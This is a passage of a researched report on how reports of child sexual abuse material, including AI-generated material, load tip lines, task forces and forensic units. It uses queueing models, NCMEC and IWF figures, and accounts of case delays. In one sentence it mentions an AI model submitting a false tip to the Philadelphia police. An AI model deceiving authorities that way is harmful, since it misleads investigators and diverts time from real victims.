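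Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, adds to the problem when software has already sorted or drafted the material. Naito cites research in which people tended to judge text as true when it was easy to read, and notes that adding explanations to AI output has often failed to reduce the bias. Bartolucci and Vivo, citing a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, write that complacency about automation gets worse under load.

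A reviewer who accepts a machine's suggestion with little scrutiny may be biased, or may be following the checking rule in a long queue. These causes can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. Training may help a reviewer who trusts the software too much, but it will do little for one who knows the risk and has no time to act on it.

### Working faster, then slower

Hospitals record workload and treatment times in detail, so they are a good place to study how load affects speed. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied heart and chest surgery patients and the staff who move patients around the hospital. Surgical patients left two days earlier when load rose by 10 per cent, and each transport trip took 30 seconds less when the transport staff's load rose by 20 per cent. But long periods of heavy load slowed the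 staff down.

Working faster adds capacity only if finished work doesn't come back. *When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014) examines services in which hurrying can cause people to return. If reviewers cut the average review from 30 minutes to 27 and one closed item in ten then comes back for another review, each item still takes an average of 30 minutes in total. The team gains no capacity, and its workload becomes less predictable.

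Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017), in *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found a more complicated pattern in hospital stays. As beds filled, patients at first stayed longer. Past a certain point, hospitals discharged them early to make room. Above 93 per cent occupancy, stays lengthened again, because staff could no longer make up for the load by working harder. The researchers estimated that using flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

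Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, reviewed many such studies and concluded that there is no single typical response to load. In their account, the time an item takes depends on how much work it needs, how fast the worker is, and how long it sits with nobody working on it, and load can affect each of these differently. When the queue is long, an investigator may read faster, but each case may need more work because leads have gone cold, and may spend longer on hold because the court is busy too. The 93 per cent figure for hospital beds should therefore not serve as a limit for a forensic unit.

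### Two outcomes at the same arrival rate

If a long queue slows the team down, a unit can get stuck with a backlog. In an invented example, the unit again closes up to 100 items a day and receives 90, and each waiting item has a 1 in 30 chance of lapsing each day. Every ten waiting items reduce the number the team can close each day by one, because reviewers have to answer people who are chasing a reply, re-sort the queue and reread half-finished files. The team still closes at least 70 items a day.

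| Backlog | Items the team can close a day | Items that lapse a day | Daily change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94 | 2 | −6 |
| 150 | 85 | 5 | 0 |
| 300 | 70 | 10 | +10 |
| 600 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 750 | 70 | 25 | −5 |

When fewer than 150 items are waiting, the backlog shrinks and the team reviews almost everything. Above 150, the backlog grows until it reaches 600. The team then closes 70 items a day and loses 20, although neither the staff nor the number of arrivals has changed.

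If the queue starts empty, a surge to 110 arrivals a day pushes the backlog past 150 in eleven days. The backlog then keeps growing even after arrivals return to 90 a day, whereas it would clear by itself if reviewers worked at a constant speed. To recover from a backlog of 600, the unit needs either arrivals below 80 a day for a while or enough temporary staff to bring the backlog under 150. Acting early takes much less effort, since a few extra reviewers in the first week would have prevented the runaway growth.

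Researchers have studied this behaviour in more general models. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025), in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*, prove that a system with two types of customer can have one stable state without a queue and others with long queues, and that random fluctuations alone can move it from one to another. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) describes a model in which customers who have had to wait take longer to serve. For many settings, usually either nobody is waiting, or many are waiting and everyone being served is a slow case.

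In *Service systems with slowdowns*, Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015) showed mathematically that if load slows the work only weakly, adjusting the staffing level is enough to restore normal performance, but if the effect is strong, the system switches at random between good and bad performance. The empirical evidence for slowdown comes mainly from hospitals, where patients who wait too long may need longer treatment. A review unit can look for the same pattern in its own records by comparing closures per reviewer-hour in weeks with short and long backlogs.

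Reviewers who skip checks as the queue grows may keep their unit out of this trap, because their output rises when it is most needed, but they also miss more. A manager who wants to know whether review still works therefore has to re-examine a sample of closed items as well as count the open ones.

### Distress and lost reviewers

Reviewing child abuse material can be deeply distressing, and some reviewers take leave, move to other duties or resign. In the queue model, this reduces C while λ stays the same.

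Suppose the unit's 50 daily hours come from ten reviewers who can each view material for five hours. With the usual 90 arrivals a day, utilisation is 0.9. If one reviewer leaves, capacity falls to 45 hours and utilisation reaches 1. If one of the remaining nine then spends an hour a day training a replacement, capacity falls to 44 hours and the backlog starts to grow. The nine may respond by viewing more material each day, which could cause another reviewer to leave.

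Limits on exposure also reduce capacity at first. Cutting each reviewer's viewing time from five hours to four would raise the workload of the full team of ten from 0.9 to 1.125 times its capacity. Losing two of the ten reviewers would reduce capacity by the same amount, and a new recruit may take months to become fully useful. The limit makes up for the lost capacity if it prevents enough departures, which a unit can judge only by tracking sick leave and resignations alongside its caseload.

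The studies of patent examiners, radiologists and hospital staff do not estimate this loss, since the people in them did not work with abuse material. Synthetic images may well add to it. A reviewer often has to look closely at an image to judge whether the child is real, and the image may be just as upsetting when the child is not real.

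## Child abuse tip lines and what fills them

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 58,000 a day. NCMEC linked fewer than one in a hundred of them to someone who possessed, made or tried to make AI CSAM. Far more contained too little information for investigators to act on, and some had nothing to do with child abuse.

### From a platform to a task force

Companies send almost all of the reports. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.18 million from platforms, storage services and other online businesses, and 170,000 from the public. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 sent any reports that year, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total.

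A company usually learns of a file because software flags it, a moderator finds it or a user complains. The company then fills in NCMEC's standard form. A good report identifies the account, includes the file or chat, and gives the internet address the user connected from, which police can trace to an internet provider and a rough location. Many phone users can share one address at once, so police may also need the port number, which helps the provider identify the customer. Federal law requires companies to file a report but lets them decide most of what goes in it.

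Hash matching saves NCMEC's analysts a lot of work because many of the files companies send are duplicates. In 2025, only about half of the 29.4 million images and 28 per cent of the 26.3 million videos were unique. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files that year with details such as the child's approximate age and whether the material shows violence.

NCMEC also looks for children in immediate danger. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports to police, about one in every 400 it received. Reviewers tend to miss targets this rare. Platforms help NCMEC's analysts by marking some reports as urgent, and internal alerts pick out others, but the analysts may still miss some.

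NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police, and "informational" if it contains too little or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. These add up to about two million more than the tip line received, and NCMEC does not explain the difference. Perhaps it counts a report more than once when the report goes to several agencies.

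About 77 per cent of reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC passes these to police in some 170 countries and territories. Another 14 per cent had no known origin. About 1.9 million reports were linked to a particular US state, and these go mainly to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, 61 regional networks of federal, state and local police. Task force staff obtain a subpoena to learn which customer was using an internet address.

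### When a detective may open a file

Police sometimes need a warrant to open files that a platform sends them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If a company's employee has already viewed a file, police can generally view it without a warrant, because they learn nothing beyond what the employee saw.

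Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that only software has checked. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four images after an automatic match, and no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that the police officer who opened them needed a warrant. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar Google report in *United States v. Miller* (2020). The same question arises when NCMEC opens a file, even though it is a private organisation, because an appeals court treated it as part of the government for this purpose in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016).

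A careful detective who cannot tell whether anyone at the company viewed the file will therefore apply for a warrant. Suppose the application takes two hours and looking at the file takes two minutes. The report then takes about sixty times as long to review because that information is missing. Companies save their moderators time and distress by reporting matches automatically, but this shifts some of the work to the task force.

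The Fourth Amendment also limits what the government can ask of platforms. US law requires companies to report abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. If the government ordered a search, a court might treat the company as its agent and exclude the evidence. NCMEC and the police can complain about a badly tuned detector, but they have to be careful about telling a company how to run it.

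### What a link to generative AI means

More than 1.5 million of the 2025 reports had some connection to generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (31 March 2026) breaks them down by what the reporting company had found.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
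| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate AI CSAM | Over 30,000 |
| Users altering existing abuse material with AI, or otherwise engaging with it | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, including chat-based exploitation | Over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000, later over 200,000 |

NCMEC has published two figures for the last row. The first, 133,000, appears in its March breakdown, an early version of its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's April release, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. A revised version of the NCMEC page gives 200,000, as did news reports in November. The 200,000 is almost certainly the later figure. It also fits the total better, because it brings the sum of the rows to 1.5 million, compared with about 1.43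 million using 133,000. NCMEC gives no reason for the change. The revised page also leaves out Amazon's reports and puts the 2025 total at "more than 400,000".

Only about one report in 3,000 at the CyberTipline fell into the category of users generating or possessing AI CSAM. NCMEC also uses a broader figure of 182,000 reports, which adds attempts to generate such material and 145,000 reports in a category about existing files. This last category is hard to interpret because the March breakdown describes users who alter or manipulate files, while the web page describes users who "engage or alter" them, which could include someone who only uploads a file to an AI service.

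Companies also fail to label some synthetic material in their reports. According to NCMEC, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies marked just over 11,000. A company that sees a suspicious file may not know how it was made, and even a specialist can find it difficult to tell whether a pictured child is real. Counting reports with an AI label therefore can't establish how much synthetic abuse material there is, because companies apply the label to a great deal of material that no AI system produced and leave many AI-generated files unlabelled.

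None of these categories is specific to tips written by AI systems, such as the false one that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Such tips would probably reach NCMEC through its public form, which receives about 470 reports a day, so even one program submitting false tips could noticeably increase that number. NCMEC has not described a flood of such tips, but it would be serious because more than 5,700 of the public's reports in 2025 came directly from victims.

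### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline described AI-generated abuse images as flooding the internet. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports.

Many readers concluded that people were using AI, perhaps Amazon's in particular, to make enormous numbers of abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn, who had studied the tip line at Stanford, was less sure. For a study published in May 2025, she and her colleagues had interviewed staff at AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC about AI CSAM, and had learned that companies ticked the form's single "Generative AI" box for different reasons. One company might mean that an image was synthetic, while another might mean that a user had typed a request for such an image or had uploaded a known photograph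 to a chatbot. Under NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking the box meant only that the image was synthetic.

A Bloomberg investigation, republished as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), provided the explanation in January 2026. Amazon had been scanning outside data, mostly from the public web, before using it to train AI models, and reporting the files that hash matching flagged as known abuse material. Amazon said none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Other companies that scan training data had sent far fewer reports, with more detail about where the files came from.

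Pfefferkorn sent *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* to her contacts at NCMEC the day the story appeared. She pointed out that at least 78 per cent of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated material, but the public had believed otherwise for six months. The press release for a Senate bill had cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. She asked NCMEC to correct the misunderstanding and to replace the single box with clearer options.

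NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting systems, which would take several years, and that it planned to add more detailed options. But it said a better form would help only if companies filled it in. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, and NCMEC wrote that "they choose not to give detail."

An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company lacked the information that makes a report actionable because of how it sourced the data. The spokesperson also said Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. Software with such a threshold accepts weaker resemblances to a known file, so it misses less but wrongly flags more. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had heard about the false positives only the week before.

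According to Amazon's account of its work against CSAM in 2025, the company made 1,098,047 reports from AI training data. Its staff later checked them, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 99.6 per cent were false positives, which the company retracted. Journalists and politicians had mistaken the reports first for reports of AI-generated images and then, after January, for reports of photographs of real victims.

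A scanner can have a low error rate and still produce a million false alarms. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one innocent file in 1,800. Genuine abuse material was much rarer than these errors, so only one report in 250 was correct.

It is less clear how much this hurt investigators. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in the Bloomberg article republished by The Star that nothing could be done with Amazon's reports. They may have taken little of NCMEC analysts' time if its software set them aside automatically, but spending one minute on each would have taken more than 18,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. NCMEC has not published how much time its analysts spent on them. The greater harm may have been to follow-up on the 4,376 genuine items, because for months nobody outside Amazon could distinguish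 them from the false positives or find out where they were online.

Amazon and NCMEC could have cleared up the confusion earlier. Pfefferkorn calculated that Amazon's AI division went from 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, which should have prompted questions at NCMEC. The full-year total implies that the division sent about 3,900 a day in the second half, after the New York Times had drawn attention to the number. Amazon also funds NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so it is hard to see why a simple explanation took so long.

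In a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating company reports to the tip line, Amazon (2026) said it had since added filters and given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files where it could. So at least some of the information missing from the original reports was recoverable. By August, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon was having people confirm each detection from the public web before it filed a report, and was including the file and its source address.

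Pfefferkorn drew hope from the January revelations, concluding that reports of AI-generated material were in fact very few. NCMEC's later breakdown only partly supports her. It lists 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI CSAM, which is a small number for the tip line, but also 30,000 attempts to generate it and 200,000 reports whose connection to AI nobody could determine.

### What an 8,400 per cent rise counts

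In November 2026 the child safety institute Childlight said that AI-linked reports of child sexual abuse had risen by more than 8,400%, from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Both counts come from NCMEC. News outlets repeated the percentage widely, and IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) is a typical headline.

These are AI-linked reports to one American tip line. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that they do not represent separate victims or images, and that NCMEC could not determine AI's role in about half of them. Childlight itself warns that reporting practices can make AI CSAM appear to surge. It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two.

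The starting point also inflates the percentage. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports only in 2023, and companies could not mark individual files as AI-generated until October of that year. Some of the growth since then must reflect companies learning to use the label. With Amazon's retracted reports included, the same calculation would give a rise of more than 31,000 per cent. The number of AI-related reports has grown a lot, but the percentage is a poor measure of how much synthetic material is in circulation.

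The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, publishes figures that are closer to a count of the material itself, because its analysts examine each file. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The IWF says AI-generated material is still a comparatively small proportion of what its analysts handle.

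*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. Both figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), so they are not comparable with the 8,029. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the annual total will be almost three times the 2025 figure.

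The IWF's figures are far smaller than NCMEC's, but they are better evidence of growth because a trained person has confirmed every item. However, analysts can count only what they have time to find and examine, so the total depends on their capacity as well as on how much material exists. If the material doubled while the IWF's staff were fully occupied, the count might barely change.

The IWF helps run a service through which children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. InternetUA reports that 420 requests in 2026 concerned pictures the children believed were faked or altered, already more than the 397 in all of 2025. The numbers are small, but each request came from a child reporting a particular picture.

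### Why companies send reports that nobody can use

Officers testified in New Mexico that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been sending them tips they could not use. Nationally, according to The Washington Times (2026), police closed 28 per cent of Facebook reports and 36 per cent of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation. It is unclear whether these percentages cover all of Meta's reports or only those on which police gave feedback.

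A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper that the company would keep refining its reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* lists changes Meta promised in June 2026, including adding port numbers alongside internet addresses, an Instagram user's last known location, and more of the surrounding conversation in WhatsApp reports.

The law encourages companies to report too much. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires them to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. It also raised the maximum fines for knowingly failing to report, which now reach $1 million for repeated failures by the largest platforms. A company faces no comparable fine for a worthless report, so in unclear cases its safest course is to send the report and let someone else decide.

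Reports rose sharply after the act. NCMEC received 8,480 trafficking reports from companies in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Enticement reports reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than two and a half times the 2024 number. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave unreported, which is probably partly true. But nearly 1.2 million of the enticement and trafficking reports came from Meta, and NCMEC told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these reports had problems of consistency and quality, and that police could not pursue many of them. At least some of the increase is therefore extra paperwork that investigators cannot act on.

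The act does help investigators in another way, by requiring companies to keep the data behind a report for a year instead of 90 days. Previously, some of the evidence would have expired before a task force with a six-month backlog reached the tip.

Meta was one of eight companies that together sent 81 per cent of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025. NCMEC described the companies' shortcomings to the committee in March 2026 and reported on their progress in August.

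| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's main complaint | Changes by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Enticement reports too thin to pursue; duplicate and fragmented reports | More notes for police; fixed a fault behind some 3,900 duplicates |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer irrelevant reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect information | People check detections before filing |
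| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Little substance in reports about chats | Longer chat histories |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing account details; adult and gore content | Account and location details |
| X.AI | Over 135,000 | Over 90 per cent originally unusable | Sent past reports again with user details |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4 per cent had location information | Locations more often included |
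| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Did not identify the child in chats | Clearer identification of victims |

Much of this flood has little to do with generative AI. TikTok was sending pictures of adults and clothed children, and when NCMEC raised the problem, the company said it had other priorities. Grindr sent real accounts without locations. Some companies reported both too much and too little. In 11 of its 11 million reports, Meta failed to alert anyone that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts.

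The companies' changes show that senders can fix much of the problem quickly when a senator asks. The effect on investigators is harder to judge, because NCMEC says that reports have "significantly improved" but the committee's summary gives no new figure for the share that police can use. The number of reports may also rise even as they improve. X.AI had already sent over 127,000 by June 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025.

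The total number of reports to the CyberTipline has grown less than these stories suggest. It received more than 20 million reports in 2024 and, excluding Amazon's false positives, about 20.3 million in 2025. Bundling duplicate reports complicates comparisons over time, but these figures give little sign that synthetic material has sharply increased the total.

### One task force's year

A state task force receives only a small share of these reports, but it has to do the investigating. Indiana's received 29,635 tips in 2025, opened 3,164 investigations and made about 500 arrests. Its load was fairly ordinary, since the 1.9 million reports that pointed to a US state average out to about 31,000 for each of the 61 task forces.

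It opened roughly one investigation for every nine tips and made one arrest for every sixty. The other tips may still have had value, since several may concern the same suspect and a task force may lack the staff to follow up promising ones. Some of the arrests probably came from tips received in earlier years.

Suppose, using invented times for illustration, that triage takes ten minutes per tip and an investigation takes 20 hours. Indiana's tips would then need about 4,900 hours of triage, and its investigations about 63,000 hours. If the number of tips doubled and staff could dismiss each new one in ten minutes, the total workload would rise by only 7 per cent.

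The extra tips add much more work if staff have to open the files to tell that they are worthless. If one in four also needs a warrant, and each application takes two hours, the same number of extra tips adds 29 per cent to the workload. A task force that had been running at 90 per cent of capacity would then reach 116 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if staff could recognise the worthless tips without opening the files.

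## Examining seized devices and deciding whether a child is real

When police search a home after a tip, they often seize several phones, computers and hard drives. Examining these devices can be the slowest part of the investigation. Some police forces in England and Wales schedule low-priority devices to wait up to 18 months before anyone examines them. These queues formed before realistic AI images became common. Now that such images are common, investigators also have to work out whether the child in a picture exists.

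### What happens to a phone

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, describes three levels of examination in *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022). At the first level, an officer connects the device to a kiosk, which previews its contents and copies some of them. This is the quick but least reliable option. At the second, trained staff in the force's digital forensic unit extract more data with specialist equipment. The third is mainly for the most serious or complex cases and for broken or encrypted devices.

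One phone may need several rounds of work. Examiners at the Arkansas State Crime Laboratory often begin with a partial copy, then try to get past the passcode, and analyse the full file system if they succeed, according to the Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *ASCL Boosts Digital Forensics Capacity, Cuts Wait Times* (2026).

Someone then has to search what the examiner has extracted. Software can compare the images with hash lists and look for keywords, but a person still has to read the relevant messages, view the unfamiliar pictures and write a report that lawyers and jurors can follow. HMICFRS notes that an average smartphone stored 16 gigabytes in 2013, while phones at the time of its inspection could hold 128, and some held 130,000 images. A single device can take days or weeks, according to Computer Weekly's *The digital forensics crisis in policing*.

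One examiner told Computer Weekly that knowing when to stop was the most stressful part of the job, because six hours spent on one image could have been spent on another suspect's computer with 30,000 images. Police complained to the inspectors that prosecutors asked for too much material on a "just-in-case basis". The inspectors thought misunderstandings between police and prosecutors had contributed to this. In the City of London, a supervisor began agreeing with prosecutors which devices to examine first, and prosecutors then made fewer requests.

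Some of the delay comes after the examination. The Scottish Police Authority's *Digital Forensics* (2025) explains that Police Scotland's laboratories still copy data onto discs and other media by hand, and that transport and weather hold up deliveries in remote areas.

### Backlogs older than generative AI

About 19,000 devices were waiting in forensic units in England and Wales in June 2020, and about 25,000 in August 2022. HMICFRS says the later figure leaves out some devices in the system. Few forces could tell the inspectors how many devices officers had seized but not yet sent to the forensic unit, and many did not know the number waiting for a kiosk.

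Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* reports that the backlog was still over 20,000 when the committee looked at it more recently, and that it had "not shrunk in years". The lower number is weak evidence of improvement, because nobody keeps a reliable national count. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told the committee that the government did not know how many delays there were or how much forces spent on forensics.

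Waiting times depend heavily on where the crime happened. HMICFRS found that some forces started low-priority examinations within days, while others scheduled similar ones up to 18 months ahead. When Computer Weekly asked forces for their figures, Greater Manchester had 1,349 devices waiting, while the City of London had 76, none for more than a month. In Northern Ireland, 112 devices had been waiting for over a year, eight of them for more than two.

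The Daily Record's *Outdated digital forensics causing major backlog in criminal cases in Scotland* reports that almost 8,000 devices were waiting to be examined in May 2026. They came from 2,691 requests, about three devices each, according to ThreatCluster's *Backlog in Digital Forensics Delays Criminal Cases in Scotland* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. Police Scotland approved 5,936 requests in 2023. If requests still arrive at that rate and the queue is roughly steady, the average wait is about five and a half months by Little's law.

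It is unclear how the force arrived at these numbers. Ten months earlier, in its *Freedom of Information Response* (2025), Police Scotland declined to say how many devices were waiting because staff would have had to check each case individually. It estimated that finding out how long each device had waited would take 495 hours. The force also had no target times for examinations. A unit in this position can't calculate its own utilisation and may not notice that it is falling behind until officers complain.

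These backlogs predate generative AI. The inspectors had counted their 25,000 devices before the IWF began monitoring AI-generated abuse images in early 2023. Scotland had 2,553 items waiting in late 2019, according to The Ferret, a Scottish news site. The queue seems to have tripled since then, but so much else changed over that period that the increase is weak evidence of AI's effect. The Scottish Police Authority estimates that over 90 per cent of crime in Scotland now has a digital element, so forensic units examine phones in cases of every kind.

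Many units are also short of staff. Hertfordshire had 23 full-time forensic staff and 11 vacancies. Kent had the equivalent of 36 full-time staff and needed ten more. Computer Weekly reports that private cybersecurity firms pay three or four times as much for less stressful work. In Scotland, hiring freezes and departures had left the laboratories understaffed, and the Scottish Police Authority paper called the risk to the service "critical".

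### What the wait does to a case

Investigators told HMICFRS about a case in which a man had raped a seven-year-old girl. She was nine by the time the police had the digital evidence to charge the suspect. In a voyeurism case, officers submitted a suspect's device in February 2020 and got the report back in September 2021.

Forensic delays may also leave suspects free without restrictions. One force told the inspectors that an officer had gone to court eight times to give evidence at bail hearings because of these delays. In some cases magistrates refused to extend bail, which left high-risk offenders under no conditions.

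In October 2025 Jones said that examination times varied considerably but that forces always prioritised urgent requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). This is only a partial safeguard, because forces must set priorities before anyone knows for certain what is on a device. In one case HMICFRS describes, a force graded a device as low priority, and months later examiners found evidence of child abuse on it. In another, a suspect in a case of indecency involving children was on bail and lived close to several schools. The force had graded the case as medium priority, and five months after submission nobody had started the examination.

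Police may also keep a victim's phone for months, and for someone escaping domestic abuse it may be the main way to reach friends and family. A senior Scottish officer describes two remedies in *Data, devices and due process* (O'Sullivan, 2026). Officers who know what they are looking for extract only that, and they use screen recordings to capture important messages quickly so the owner can get the phone back sooner.

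The number of cases in England and Wales that police closed because the victim no longer supported the investigation rose by 35 per cent between 2017 and 2021. HMICFRS suspects that forensic delays contributed but can't show how much. Nearly all of the increase came before 2020, and the number then stayed roughly level while the device backlog grew by a third, so the link is probably not simple.

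Delays also cause some prosecutions to fail. An examiner in northern England told Computer Weekly that courts had thrown out a few cases because the digital evidence wasn't ready. The same article says that more than 30,000 prosecutions collapsed in England and Wales between October 2020 and September 2024 because of lost, damaged or missing evidence. That figure covers evidence of every kind, so forensic queues can't account for all of it. In Scotland, late digital evidence can force courts to adjourn trials. The average High Court case there takes two years and four months from police report to verdict, according to O'Sullivan.

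### How Arkansas cleared its phones

A laboratory can reduce a serious backlog, as the Arkansas State Crime Laboratory has done. It took an average of 667 days to complete a mobile device case in 2023, 479 days in 2025 and about 70 days in 2026. By 18 June 2026 it had assigned every waiting phone to an examiner, and none of those phones had arrived before March. The laboratory aims to reach 30 days.

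The laboratory added one examiner in July 2024 and changed its workflow. The announcement does not separate the effects of the two changes. If a new phone faced a wait of 667 days, the laboratory had almost two years' worth of phones waiting. To clear them within 23 months of the new examiner's arrival, it would have had to finish examining nearly two phones for every one that came in. One extra person could achieve that only in a tiny team, so the new workflow must have helped a lot, unless the queue was shorter than the turnaround time suggests, for example because police had withdrawn old requests.

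The laboratory's average turnaround stays high while staff work through the oldest cases, because a case that has waited two years counts as two years in the average when it closes. A manager who looked only at the 2025 figure might have wrongly concluded that the new examiner was making little difference.

Arkansas still has a backlog of computers, which take longer to examine than phones. The laboratory's improvement is also recent, and a wave of new cases could undo it if the laboratory has little spare capacity.

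In Britain, the Bedfordshire force sent specialists to crime scenes to help decide which devices to seize, and reduced both its demand and its backlog. But HMICFRS found that some forces had bought vans equipped for digital examinations and left them unused because nobody had the training. The Scottish officer in O'Sullivan's article argues for investing in technology and process more than in people, whereas the Arkansas department described the extra examiner as critical.

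### Files that no hash list knows

The backlog figures count devices, so they can't be used to measure how much work synthetic files add. A phone with ten thousand AI-generated images counts as one device, the same as a phone with none. We can still see how these images take up an examiner's time.

Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated image, so a person has to look at it. The same is true of a new photograph, but an AI system can produce new images much faster than an abuser with a camera.

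Suppose a suspect's computer holds 10,000 abuse images, and hash lists recognise all but 500. At ten seconds each, an examiner can view the remaining 500 in 83 minutes. If the computer also held 2,000 synthetic images that nobody had seen before, the collection would be a fifth larger, but viewing the unknown files would take almost seven hours.

Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using AI to make obscene images of children. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them depicting child sexual abuse, according to a court filing quoted by The Independent. Viewing each image once for ten seconds would take about 36 hours.

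If a suspect generated images at home and never shared them, adding them to a hash list saves no other investigator any time.

The effect on a whole unit may still be modest. Suppose an average device takes 20 hours, and one device in ten contains the extra 2,000 synthetic images from the example. The average time per device, τ, then rises by less than 3 per cent. In a unit with plenty of spare time, hardly anyone would notice. In a unit at 95 per cent utilisation, a device's average time in the system would more than double by the single-reviewer formula. In the many units that already have more work than they can do, the backlog would grow a little faster.

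### Deciding whether there is a child to find

When investigators find an abuse image they don't recognise, they try to identify the child. They may study the room, the clothes or a voice in the background, compare the face with those of known victims, and ask police elsewhere for help. If the image is synthetic, they may be looking for a child who doesn't exist.

Looking closely at an image is no longer a reliable way to tell whether it is synthetic. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) says that, except in complex videos with several people, its analysts no longer find irregularities in AI-generated content beyond minor blurring that untrained people would struggle to see. Often, analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never happened. This doesn't help with a child they have never seen before.

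The analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably count some synthetic images as photographs. The foundation warns that its count of AI-generated material may therefore be too low. If AI images keep improving, the misclassified share is likely to grow.

Detection software can help, but its results are easy to misread. A hypothetical detector might correctly label 95 per cent of synthetic images and wrongly label 2 per cent of photographs as synthetic. If an investigator ran it on 1,000 unfamiliar abuse images, of which 20 were synthetic, it would label 19 of those 20 as synthetic, but also about 20 of the 980 photographs, so about half of the images it labelled synthetic would show real children.

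If 500 of the 1,000 images were synthetic, only about 2 per cent of the pile would show real children. The same detector is therefore much safer to rely on where synthetic images are common. Synthetic images are not yet common at the Internet Watch Foundation, but they may make up nearly everything on a particular suspect's computer.

Investigators who dismiss a photograph as synthetic may leave a child with an abuser. They therefore have good reason to treat a doubtful image as real, even though mistaking a synthetic image for a photograph wastes time and may make other children wait longer for help. A convincing synthetic image can take as much time as a photograph, or more, because investigators are searching for a child who doesn't exist.

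When someone alters an image of a real child, the child exists but the abuse shown may never have happened. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF, the anti-exploitation network ECPAT and Interpol found that at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit fakes in the past year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Investigators may overlook a child the suspect knows if they close such a case because the image is "only AI", or may question a child about an assault that never took place if they assume the image is a photograph.

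The foundation also describes a survivor it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, but offenders have trained AI models on those images to produce new ones. An investigator who doesn't recognise her could easily conclude that a small child is in danger today.

One suspect may have both abuse images of real children and AI-generated material. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man who had received abuse images of real children and had also used an AI website to depict female celebrities as abused minors. Prosecutors charged the AI images as obscenity, according to the US Department of Justice (2026). Someone had to separate the two kinds of images before prosecutors could choose the charges.

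### When possessing a synthetic image is a crime

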